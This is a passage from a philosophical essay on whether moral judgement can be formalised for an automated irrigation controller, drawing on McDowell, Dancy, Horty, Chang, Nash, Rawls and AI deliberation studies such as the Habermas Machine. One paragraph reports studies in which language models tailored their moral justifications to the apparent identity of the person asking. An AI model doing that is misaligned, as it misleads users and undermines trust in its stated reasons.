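The simplest option is for the controller to follow local norms as it finds them, which requires only that a formal model identify those norms correctly. This is fine for the colour of flags, but it would keep the gate shut to the newcomers, perhaps more reliably than before. Neighbours enforce norms unevenly, and one of them might leave a gate open some night out of pity while the others pretend not to notice. A controller that logs every opening would stop that. It would also make offenders easy to catch, and in models like Boyd and Richerson's, any norm is easier to sustain when punishing offenders takes less effort.

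Engineers could instead let the controller follow local norms within fixed limits, such as a minimum of 5 units of water a week for every household. Out of 90 units, the newcomers would get 5 and the others about 9.4 each. That might save the crop, although the newcomers would still get little more than half as much as their neighbours. The model would need limits that the nine cannot override by agreement, stated in quantities that the sensors can measure. It would also need a list of protected households from a source other than the norm, because a limit that covers only the original nine would not protect the tenth. It would still allow any wrong that nobody thought to set a limit on.

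Third, the controller could judge each norm by a further standard, such as a set of weighted values or what all ten households could agree to. This could detect unfairness that stays within the limits, but mistakes would be more dangerous. Unlike a household, the controller has nothing to lose by breaking a norm, and if it overrode rules whenever they failed its standard, the households could no longer plan around their turns. They might well go back to operating the gates themselves.

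The controller could, though, judge a norm without overriding it. It could keep to the households' rule within the limits and report to the council each week how much the newcomers' crop has suffered and how much everyone else would have lost under equal shares. The nine might ignore the report, but they could no longer say that they didn't know. To produce the report, the engineers would still have to formalise a standard of fairness that a program can apply, including to families who arrived after the standard was written.

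## Whether moral judgement can be put into rules or numbers

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could write moral judgement down as rules. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, uses the example of a kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. Such a person must also recognise when the right act will upset somebody, for instance because it respects another person's rights. McDowell therefore thinks of virtue as a single complex ability, much like perception, to see what each situation requires, and denies that anyone could turn it into a code of conduct.

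Applied to machines, the argument goes:

1. People with good judgement can often tell what to do in situations that nobody has met before.
2. Any finite set of rules, applied mechanically, will sometimes give an answer that these people can see is wrong.
3. So their judgement does not consist in applying a finite set of rules.
4. So a program that only applies such rules will sometimes go wrong where they would not.

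McDowell supports the second premise by describing what happens when people try to write a code. After the barn fire, the council could add an exception for burning buildings. Next summer a family might open its gate to save an empty shed that it was about to pull down, while a neighbour's seedlings die for lack of the water. The council would reject this result without having changed its mind, because the exception never fully captured what it meant. McDowell expects the same problem to recur if the council adds a further condition. This describes the drafting of bylaws well, but a series of failed codes does not prove that every code must fail.

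Jonathan Dancy gives a more general reason to expect failure. Dancy is the best-known particularist, which is what philosophers call someone who denies that morality depends on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates Dancy's view with a funny remark. That it is funny can be a reason to make it in one situation, a reason not to make it in another, and no reason either way in a third. On the channel, the fact that a field is dry is usually a reason to open its gate, but other facts can change that:

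| Further fact | Effect |
|---|---|
| A crop that needs water is growing there | Enables the reason: in an empty field, dryness would not matter |
| The crop is only a week old | Strengthens it |
| Rain is due tomorrow | Weakens it |
| Cut hay is lying in the field | Defeats it: the dryness is now a reason to leave the gate shut |

Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples are not ultimate reasons. A field's dryness matters only because a crop may die and a family may lose its living. Deeper reasons may always count the same way, either for or against an act. Crisp's example is that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being, which seems always to count against the act. If so, the cattle's thirst would count in every situation.

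Even if every reason can count for an act in one case and against an act in another, rules may still describe when it does each. The table is a small set of such rules. Kant arguably held a view like this, on which a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law. Dancy replies that these rules, if they existed, would be "cosmic accidents", and that moral philosophy should not be a search for accidents. The engineers could still use an accidental rule as well as any other.

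According to Berker's *Particular Reasons* (2007), particularists think nobody can state in finite terms when a fact gives rise to a reason, or how the reasons in a situation combine into a verdict. Berker argues that the claim about combining reasons leaves particularists without a clear idea of what a reason is. If we can say nothing general about how a field's dryness affects what we should do, it is hard to see what it means for the dryness to "count in favour" of watering.

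The first premise is also a problem for particularists. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless the facts that matter were finite in number and affected one another in regular ways. Some particularists answer that even wise people can fail in completely unfamiliar situations. That is plausible, but the more often wise people fail, the lower the standard a program must meet to match them.

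The argument therefore shows only that any code short enough for a council to write and read will very likely go wrong sometimes, not that every finite code must. That is reason enough to let somebody overrule the controller.

### Continuing in the same way

*Can Machines Act Ethically?* (Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, 2025) explains why it may seem that good judgement must follow some rule, even if nobody can state it. On this view, acting rationally means acting consistently towards some end, and it is hard to see how people could be consistent without following something like a rule.

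McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes the correct numbers up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that this is the same as before. This continuation is consistent with everything the pupil wrote earlier. Repeating the instruction "add 2" does not help, because the pupil claims to be following it. Saul Kripke (1982) read Wittgenstein as raising the sceptical problem that no fact about a person settles which rule she has been following. McDowell concludes, more mildly, that we are right to be confident that people will write 1002 after 1000, but that our confidence rests on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, which the words of the rule cannot replace.

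Suppose an irrigation bylaw assigns turns gate by gate down the channel, and one family installs a second gate. Everyone on the channel may see at once that the family does not get a second turn, although the bylaw seems to give it one. A newcomer acting in good faith, or a program, might apply the bylaw literally and allow the second turn.

This problem affects arithmetic as much as ethics, and calculators still add correctly, so it is no evidence that moral judgement is harder to program than addition. But it shows that clearly worded rulings can cause the same trouble as vague ones when neighbours enforce the rules.

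### Duties and defaults

The philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) tried to keep general duties while allowing for exceptions. He listed several kinds, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming others, which philosophers now call pro tanto duties. Each always counts in favour of an act, but a more important duty can override it. In the barn fire, the family has a duty to keep to the turns it agreed to and a duty to prevent serious harm. On Ross's view both duties still apply, which helps explain why the family might owe its neighbours some water afterwards. But Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless rules about what to do overall. A controller could use his list to identify the relevant duties on the night of the fire, but not to decide whether to open the gate.

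The logician John Horty offers a way to resolve such conflicts. *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), a paper that Horty later expanded into a book, treats reasons as defaults, a relative of the defeasible rules that some programs use for norms. Two defaults for the channel might be:

- D1: If it is another household's turn, keep your gate shut.
- D2: If a building is on fire, open your gate.

On the night of the fire, both conditions hold, so the logic gives two consistent sets of conclusions, called extensions. In the first the gate should stay shut, and in the second it should open. If D2 has priority over D1, only the second extension remains, and the gate should open because a building is on fire.

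Horty's logic can also derive the priorities from further defaults, and one default can switch off another. Suppose the fire brigade has set fire to a shed for practice. A default about practice fires could switch off D2, and the fire would be no reason to open the gate. The same set of defaults can therefore make a fire a reason in one case but not in another. Horty's position is accordingly more moderate than Dancy's, as Thomason (2012) observes in a review of the book *Reasons as Defaults*.

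Switching off a reason also captures something that weights miss. McDowell holds that virtuous people sometimes treat a reason as silenced instead of weighing it against others. When courage requires an act, the danger gives a brave person no reason at all, in that situation, to hold back. Similarly, if a child falls into the channel, a decent farmer shuts off the flow without treating the lost water as a drawback. A weighted sum would usually recommend the same act, but it would still count the water as a loss.

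Horty's logic still requires a good deal of judgement, because somebody has to supply the defaults and enough priorities to settle conflicts between them. If a conflict remains, the engineers must decide whether the controller should pick one extension or accept only what all the extensions share, which in this case would not determine what to do with the gate. Thomason adds that nobody seems to have a good theory of how an agent would learn defaults, because it is unclear how to tell evidence against a default from an exception to it. If the neighbours do not object when a family waters its seedlings out of turn, a learning controller could conclude either that seedlings are an exception or that the rule about turns no longer applies.

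### When neither option is better

Suppose a little water is left in September. It could save a row of walnut trees that the channel's founders planted (W), or a late bean crop worth $2,000 to one family (B). A household that has thought hard about the choice may find that neither use is better. The obvious explanation is that the two are equally good, but the small-improvement argument suggests otherwise:

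1. W is not better than B, and B is not better than W.
2. B+, which is the same crop at a price of $2,050, is better than B.
3. B+ is not better than W.
4. If W and B were equally good, anything better than B would also be better than W.
5. So W and B are not equally good, although neither is better.

The second and fourth premises are hard to reject, so critics usually attack the others. Perhaps one use of the water is better but the household can't tell which. Anyone who says this has to explain what the household is missing, since it may already know everything about the trees and the beans. Or "better" may be vague, like "bald", so that "W is better than B" is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

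The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes instead that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Options on a par can still be compared. One argument for this starts with a single dying walnut tree, which clearly matters less than the bean crop. If we then add healthy trees one at a time until the whole row is there, it would be odd for one more tree to suddenly make the comparison impossible, so the whole row must be comparable with the beans too. Critics distrust arguments that rely on many small steps, because a similar argument about single hairs would prove that nobody is bald.

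Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a more serious choice, between risking severe poverty in a democracy and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They call such cases preferential gaps and cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. A utility function cannot represent a gap because it gives every option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

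A partial ordering can represent a gap, because it may leave some pairs of options unranked. For the water in September, it would contain only the fact that B+ is better than B. Engineers can also use a set of utility functions and call one option better only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Take the earlier scores for equal turns (E) and crop need (N), and let the weight of equality be anything from 0.4 to 0.6:

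| Rule | Equality | Harvest | Total with weight 0.4 | Total with weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.660 | 0.740 |
| N | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.740 | 0.660 |
| N+ (N with a slightly better harvest) | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.752 | 0.668 |
| Half by turns, half by need | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

N+ beats N at every weight, but neither of them beats E at every weight, and E doesn't beat either of them at every weight. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The controller can still use the model to make some decisions. The mixed rule beats the other three at every weight, so the controller should choose it if it is available.

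If the mixed rule is not available, the model cannot choose between E and N+. It also cannot tell whether two options are on a par, impossible to compare, or ranked in a way the engineers don't know, because the same set of functions fits all three cases. Somebody must also choose exact limits for the range of weights. If the range ran only from 0.49 to 0.51, N+ would beat E at every weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving each option an interval of utilities. This takes less information but can lose important comparisons between options. For example, N's interval runs from 0.660 to 0.740 and N+'s from 0.668 to 0.752. Because these intervals overlap, a controller that used only them would not rank N+ above N, even though N+ is better.

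Gaps can also cause trouble over time. A controller might replace N+ with E one summer because E is not worse, then replace E with N the next summer because N is not worse, and end up with a worse rule than it started with. It can avoid this by remembering which options it has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a rational agent does not need the complete preferences that expected utility theory assumes. That seems right, but where a gap remains, the households need another way to choose, such as a vote or a coin toss.

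### What preferences and plain text leave out

Even a set of utility functions records only which options are better, not why. Philosophers call "better" a thin concept because it evaluates something without describing it. "Generous", "cruel" and "neighbourly" are thick concepts, which do both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from thick concepts and other reasons. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the criticism to values written as plain text, such as the principles that companies give to chatbots. Together the two papers suggest this argument:

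1. To apply a value to a new case as people would endorse, a system has to represent the reasons behind it.
2. Preferences do not contain those reasons.
3. Plain text can mention them, but does not settle how to apply them or how they relate to one another.
4. So neither preferences nor plain text is enough to apply values reliably to new cases.

The three households that rank seniority first for different reasons illustrate the second premise. Edelman and colleagues add that when a society comes to reject slavery, a model based on preferences represents this as a change in tastes, with nothing to show that it was an improvement.

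Defenders of preferences can reply that a utility function may take values as inputs, as the weighted sums for equality and harvest do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this reply but think it oversimplifies many values. To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, you have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to it. This is a good objection to simple measurements such as hours of water, but a weaker one to numbers in general, since a program could reason this way and then produce a score.

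McDowell and others make the stronger claim that thick concepts are "shapeless". On this view, cruel acts have nothing in common that can be described without evaluative concepts. If that is true, no list of measurements will pick out cruel acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalists want an argument that rules out a hidden pattern, which somebody might discover after learning which acts are cruel.

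To support the third premise, Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot told to be helpful could give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. They expect its interpretation of "helpful" to vary from case to case, and they expect every patch to have unforeseen effects. How much the interpretation varies is an empirical question that an invented example cannot settle. Edelman and colleagues also exempt law from this criticism, because legal systems add precedents, roles and procedures for interpretation. The problem is therefore with text on its own, and a council that kept a record of its rulings might largely avoid it.

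Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model human decisions in three stages:

1. *Evaluate.* A separate procedure judges the options by each value, for example how equal and how productive each way of sharing the water is.
2. *Commensurate.* Another procedure combines these judgements as far as the situation allows, if possible with a justification, and leaves a gap where they can't be combined.
3. *Decide.* A final procedure picks an action that fits the resulting order, which may be partial.

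Unlike a single weighted sum, this lets people trade equality against harvest in one situation and refuse to do so in another.

Edelman and colleagues call for "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts what can count as a sentence but not what people say. Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method developed by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, and keeps only what they care about for its own sake. Someone who began by quoting the Bible might end up caring about whether the girl can talk to mentors she trusts. Participants then judge whether a person would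 become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. These judgements form a graph, which the researchers use to find the values that the group considers wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but it measures what people think of the procedure. Edelman and colleagues say it is still an open question whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI system. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their other examples include models of what people could agree to and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's program for learning norms, which was tested in a simulated orchard.

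Any such grammar also excludes something. Edelman and colleagues, for example, would leave out the goal of acquiring wealth because it only serves other ends, but a family that has been poor for three generations may disagree. A model that includes people's reasons can also include bad ones. If the nine households explained in detail that they refuse water to newcomers out of loyalty to one another, a thick model would represent their unjust rule more faithfully than a ranking could.

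### Whether a trained network escapes the problem

The argument against finite codes is about rules that people write down, but nobody writes down the rules by which a trained network judges cases. One reason Halpern and colleagues give for training AI systems on human feedback is that people's judgements rest partly on tacit knowledge, and people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it. Grammar is an encouraging precedent, because most people can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to say which rule it breaks, yet language models have learned to write grammatically from examples.

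Learning from examples also fits McDowell's account of moral education. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases, says a little about why, and relies on the pupil to continue. McDowell thinks it would be even more remarkable for the pupil to guess a hidden formula from so little than to continue without one. Networks usually need far more examples than a child, but they too can handle new cases without being given a formula.

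Some evidence suggests that neural networks judge moral questions as people do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model called Delphi gave answers to moral dilemmas that many people found intuitive, and that small changes of context misled it less than they misled earlier models. Larger language models also mostly agree with average human answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident.

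A trained network is a formalisation in the sense of an exact procedure, and it is finite. If one judged every case correctly, it would refute the claim that nothing finite can do so, but it might not contain anything that philosophers would call a principle. Particularists and generalists mostly agree that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, so in theory a function from ordinary facts to correct verdicts exists. They do not count this function as a principle, because it might be an enormous list of unrelated cases, full of irrelevant detail, that explains nothing. A correct network could be just as unhelpful to a family that wants to know why it lost its water.

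Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that machine learning does not avoid the problem. Practical wisdom as Aristotle understood it, they argue, works neither by rules nor by generalising from past cases, so a machine that generalises from data cannot have it. They may well be right about virtue, but the households need the controller to reach good decisions, and it might do so without being virtuous.

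They have more reason to worry that they cannot check how a model reaches its judgements. Researchers can now inspect networks to some extent. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes simple detectors trained to find six moral themes, such as care and fairness, in the internal activity of language models. The themes were related but distinct. When a dilemma set two of them against each other, those two themes made up only part of the model's representation of the dilemma, and most of it was specific to the conflict. Dancy might welcome this result, since it suggests that the model does more than add up separate considerations. But knowing that a model represents a conflict between care and fairness is not enough to predict how it will resolve the conflict.

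A household could ask a language model for its reasons, as it would ask a neighbour, but the answer may not be informative. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models' judgements of particular cases did not match the principles they had endorsed, and in which models adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. People do both too, but a person's neighbours remember what she said last year and can hold her to it, and an argument that persuades her may change how she acts from then on. If a household persuades the model in conversation, the model's weights stay the same unless engineers retrain it.

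The remaining worry is that a network, like Wittgenstein's pupil, can agree with the households in every case they have tested and then continue in a way that none of them would. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that where people's answers about self-driving cars were divided, models tended to give one answer almost every time, and that how well models agreed with people depended on the language of the question. A controller might therefore handle a dispute as the households would when it is described in English, but handle the same dispute differently in Spanish, and nobody would find out unless they tested both.

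Dancy faces a similar question about people. Critics say that a society needs shared principles in order to cooperate, and Dancy answers that we can mostly rely on people to do what is right in the circumstances. A review of his 2004 book, *Ethics without Principles*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an imaginary particularist called Patty, who is predictable because she reliably assesses the reasons in each situation. Her neighbours can predict what she will do if they can assess the same reasons and expect her to see what they see. They can expect this of Patty because they have grown up with people like her, but for a network they have only its record so far, which is least informative about the unusual cases in which they most need good judgement.

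The households could still use a network in those cases without trusting it to make the final decision. The gates could normally follow the bylaws, while the network looks for cases where following them seems wrong. On the night of the barn fire, it could open the gate at once, and the council could decide the next morning whether the family should lose an hour of water. If the network misses such a case, the family is no worse off than under the bylaws alone. If it raises a false alarm, the neighbours lose some water, which the council can give back. Each ruling would also add a precedent, with the council's reasons, that the households can read and dispute.

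## Modelling what people could agree to

The council can settle the dispute over the barn fire because all nine households accept its rulings. The tenth household has no seat on the council and no reason to accept its decisions. That household's crop will fail because the nine refuse to share or sell any water. Contractualists, who think of morality as a matter of agreement, would ask whether everyone affected could accept this refusal under suitable conditions. This standard relies on what people want and value, but it does not endorse all their norms. Each of the nine would sell water to the newcomers at a good price if the others did. An agreement to allow sales, which the present norm forbids, could therefore leave all ten households better off.

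In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued for applying this idea to AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People hold different moral views, and many of these views are reasonable.
2. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone.
3. An AI system built on one theory would therefore impose it on people who reject it.
4. So designers should look for principles that people with different views can all endorse as fair.

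People can support the same principle for different reasons. One household may support equal turns because water is a gift from God, and another because turns prevent fights. They need to agree only about the gates, not about how to live. Gabriel does not treat local support as enough, because a widely supported practice can still oppress some members of a society.

Someone who is certain of a moral theory may see no reason to compromise on it, so the argument will persuade only people who object to imposing even their own view. People can also agree on a word such as "fair" while disagreeing about what to do, so formal models of agreement have to be more specific than such words.

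### Bargaining

In 1950 John Nash modelled agreement as a bargain in which each party compares a deal with what it would get if the talks failed, known as its disagreement payoff. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Here each u is one party's utility from the deal, and each d is that party's disagreement payoff. Suppose two neighbours share a leaking side channel. Without a deal, the upstream neighbour gets 6 units of water a week and the downstream neighbour gets 2. If they repair the leak together, they have 12 units a week to divide, and a unit is worth the same to either of them.

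| Upstream, downstream | Upstream's gain | Downstream's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 8, 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9, 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The solution is 8 and 4, so the neighbours share the gain equally but receive different amounts of water. If the downstream neighbour doubled all their reported utilities, every product would double and the same deal would still have the highest product. Unlike adding up utilities, the method therefore does not require anyone to compare one household's utility with another's.

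Nash proved that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions. It wastes no possible gain, treats parties in identical positions alike, does not depend on the scales used to measure each party's gains, and stays the same if someone rules out deals the parties would not have chosen anyway. The last condition is open to dispute. Suppose the upstream field cannot use more than 8 units. Nash's solution is still 8 and 4, but the downstream neighbour could complain that upstream now gets its largest possible gain while downstream gets only half of its own. A rival solution gives both neighbours the same fraction of their largest possible gain, so upstream gets 7⅓ units and downstream gets 4⅔. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025), a review of contractualism in philosophy and psychology, explains that the philosopher David Gauthier at first favoured a rule of this kind.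 So even for two perfectly rational neighbours, the modeller has to choose between different accounts of what they would agree to.

### Behind a veil of ignorance

Bargainers who know their own position can exploit it. The upstream neighbour, for example, gets twice as much as the downstream one because it would have had more water even without an agreement. John Rawls removed this advantage by imagining that people choose rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. John Harsanyi had earlier used a similar device, separately from his theorem about adding up utilities, but the two disagreed about what people would choose.

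Harsanyi thought the people choosing a rule should assume an equal chance of being anyone and pick the rule with the highest average utility. With the utilities given earlier for the nine households, that rule is crop need. Rawls thought they would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would protect themselves against the worst outcome. This favours equal turns, since crop need leaves some households with a utility of only 1.

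Harsanyi objected that anyone who followed Rawls's rule in daily life could never cross a road. Rawls intended it for a choice made only once, about the basic institutions of society, where a bad result could be intolerable. The households' choice falls between these two cases. Harsanyi's rule seems more sensible if a utility of 1 stands for a poor harvest that a family can make up next year, and Rawls's seems more sensible if it stands for losing the farm.

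T. M. Scanlon's contractualism has no veil of ignorance. Under his test, which Le Pargneux quotes, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle because it harms them, treats them unfairly or restricts their freedom. This fits how neighbours argue, but a program would need a way to tell which objections are reasonable.

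### Cheaper substitutes for negotiation

The households cannot hold a meeting every time someone wants to open a gate. Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman suggest that everyday moral thinking approximates the result of a negotiation at a lower cost, a theory they call resource-rational contractualism. According to Le Pargneux, the theory treats rules, the weighing of consequences and imagined agreements as different ways of doing this. On the channel, the options might be:

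| Method | Example | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bargaining | The households meet and agree | High |
| Simulated bargaining | "Would the others agree to this if I could ask them?" | Medium |
| Universalisation | "What if everyone felt free to do this?" | Medium |
| Following a rule | "It isn't my turn, so I leave my gate shut" | Low |

The rule gives the wrong answer on the night of the barn fire, but a family that imagines asking its neighbours will know at once what they would say.

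Some people seem to think like this. In experiments that Le Pargneux reviews, a stranger offers someone a large sum to paint a neighbour's house blue without permission. Many participants thought it acceptable to take the offer if the sum was large enough to compensate the neighbour, and they were more willing to allow it if the neighbour was reasonable. In a follow-up, about a third of participants always simulated the bargain, a third always applied the rule about other people's property, and a third switched to simulation when more was at stake.

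Universalisation is useful for acts that do no harm unless many people do them. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave 608 participants a story about a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish. A new hook catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. One man, John, wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, none of the others are interested in it. In the second, they would all like to use it but hold back because they worry about the fish. John's act is harmless in both versions, but 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first and only 44% in the second.

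The participants might have inferred a norm against the hook from the others' restraint. To test this, the researchers gave another 250 people a story in which the others all avoid the hook out of commitment to traditional fishing. John's act was acceptable to 51% when too many hooks would destroy the fish stock, and to 93% when no number of hooks could. The others' restraint was the same in both cases, so an inferred norm cannot explain the difference.

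The researchers' model compares two imagined worlds:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) is the total utility if nobody acts, and U(n) is the total if all n people who want to act do so. The parameter τ sets how much the difference between these totals matters, and β represents a general leaning towards or against acceptance. The model counts only those who want to act. If it counted everyone, becoming a dentist would be rated unacceptable, because society would collapse if everyone became one.

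Many people do not universalise, though. In a later experiment, only 27% of participants changed their answers when the number of interested people changed, while 55% always accepted John's act and 18% always rejected it. Those who do universalise seem to consider everyone's welfare. In another version, John runs a tour boat and does not need the fish, but the share who accepted his act still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen shared his interest. However, "everyone" here meant the people who already used the lake, and the newcomers do not yet use the channel.

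Universalisation can also help language models cooperate. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) describes simulated groups of language-model agents that shared a limited resource, such as a stock of fish. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The paper reports that groups given this sentence lasted four months longer on average and used the resource 24% more efficiently. The sentence also gave the agents the amount, which they might otherwise have got wrong, so better information may explain part of the gain.

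### Teaching a machine when to bargain

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems choose among these methods case by case. In one formal version, the system picks the method with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the method)

Simulating a bargain takes computing time and the trouble of asking people. On an ordinary night, the rule about turns takes little of either and gives much the same answer, so the controller should use the rule. Simulating a bargain is worth the time and trouble on the night of a fire.

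The Nash solution does not depend on the scale used for each household's utility, but subtracting a cost from the product makes the scale matter. Doubling one household's utility scale doubles the product without changing the cost, so the choice of scale can determine whether the controller simulates a bargain. Engineers who used this formula would therefore need a common scale.

The researchers tested the general idea on four language models with 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent may open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, the relevant rule and a simulated bargain gave the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. Models told to apply rules wrote short answers and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain got nearly everything right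 but wrote the most. Those told to choose a method first fell in between, and the smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from this instruction.

The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what a bargain should produce. The experiment therefore shows that the models could simulate a bargain, and could often tell when it was worth the effort, but not that the owner of the file would have agreed. Ronald Dworkin made a related objection to Rawls, that a hypothetical agreement is not binding. A controller that opens a gate because the neighbours "would have agreed" is guessing. That is good enough in a fire, but the controller should ask them when there is time.

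### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether AI could help people reach an actual agreement. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. It worked in four steps:

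1. The members of a small group, usually five people, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements. A reward model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predictions.
3. The members ranked the best drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revised the statement in the light of the criticisms, and the members voted again.

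This reward model made a separate prediction for each person, unlike the usual kind. The voting rule, the Schulze method, prevents near-copies of a draft from splitting the vote. In the channel case, the majorities form a circle, so the method would disregard the narrowest one, the 5-to-4 win of seniority over equal turns, and choose equal turns.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 439 people formed 75 groups, and one member of each group wrote statements to compete with the machine's, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. These human mediators were not professionals. Their statements were somewhat shorter than the machine's, but people still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

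Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. The gap grew by about 8 points on average after people used the machine, but did not grow in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Groups also seem to have moved closer together after a human mediator won the vote, so mediation in general may be the cause.

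The first statements gave minority views a weight of 29%, the same as their share of the groups, and this rose to 36% after the criticisms. The method therefore gave dissenters some influence, at least in groups of five. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on about five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

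The machine did not check facts, so ill-informed opinions could produce an ill-informed statement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the ratings cannot distinguish people who have reasoned their way to common ground from people who have been given wording that nobody minds. All ten households might endorse "Everyone here values fair access to water", but that would not get water to the newcomers' field. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect that participants trusted the system partly because they thought it was more objective than it was. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's view that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair summary without sharing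 every view in it.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, presented at a 2025 workshop, members of the same team discuss how to improve the method (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They warn that the reward model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English, and suggest letting participants see and correct its predictions. They also expect that simply seeking endorsement from a very large group could lead to bland statements. One remedy would be to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the results in stages.

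*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a guarantee based on vetoes, under which a group can block a share of the possible statements roughly equal to its share of the members. A tenth of the households could then block the tenth of the statements they liked least. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans, in which talking to a chatbot about one's own views beforehand improved the discussion that followed by about 0.3 standard deviations. *Habermolt* (2026) lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take up so much of the participants' time. That saves effort, but until people confirm the result, it is again a guess about what they would accept.

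### The tenth household at the table

Whatever the method, the newcomers' share depends on the terms on which they take part. Suppose again that the channel carries 90 units of water a week, or 105 if the newcomers help to clear silt. If utility is simply the amount of water, the Nash solution gives:

| Terms of the talks | Each of the nine | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomers have no seat | 10 | 0 |
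| They have a seat, and without a deal the nine keep all 90 units | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| They have a seat, and without a deal a court divides the 90 units equally among all ten | 10.5 | 10.5 |

In both the second and third rows, each of the ten gains 1.5 units from the deal. The newcomers' share is seven times as large in the third row only because they would get 9 units if the talks failed. If the newcomers are too ill to help, each party gets its disagreement payoff, so the newcomers get nothing under the second row's terms and 9 units under the third's.

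A veil of ignorance removes the effect of disagreement payoffs. People who might turn out to be any of the ten households would choose equal shares under Rawls's rule. They would also do so under Harsanyi's rule if an extra unit is worth less to a household that already has plenty. The ill family would be as safe as the others. But a veil that covers only the original nine households would not protect the newcomers, because nobody behind it could turn out to be one.

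Payment makes an agreement easier. If the newcomers can offer a good price, all ten can gain from allowing sales, even if the nine would keep all the water without a deal. This doesn't help a family that cannot pay. The argument also assumes that the nine care mainly about water and money. If the engineers count the nine households' disapproval of selling to newcomers as a loss, strong enough disapproval could rule out every deal, and the model would reproduce the norm it was supposed to test.

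### Whether fairness has to come first

Critics of contractualism argue that it is circular:

1. What people would agree to depends on who takes part, what they know, and what they get without a deal.
2. An agreement from an unfair starting point can itself be unfair. The newcomers might accept 1.5 units only because the alternative is nothing.
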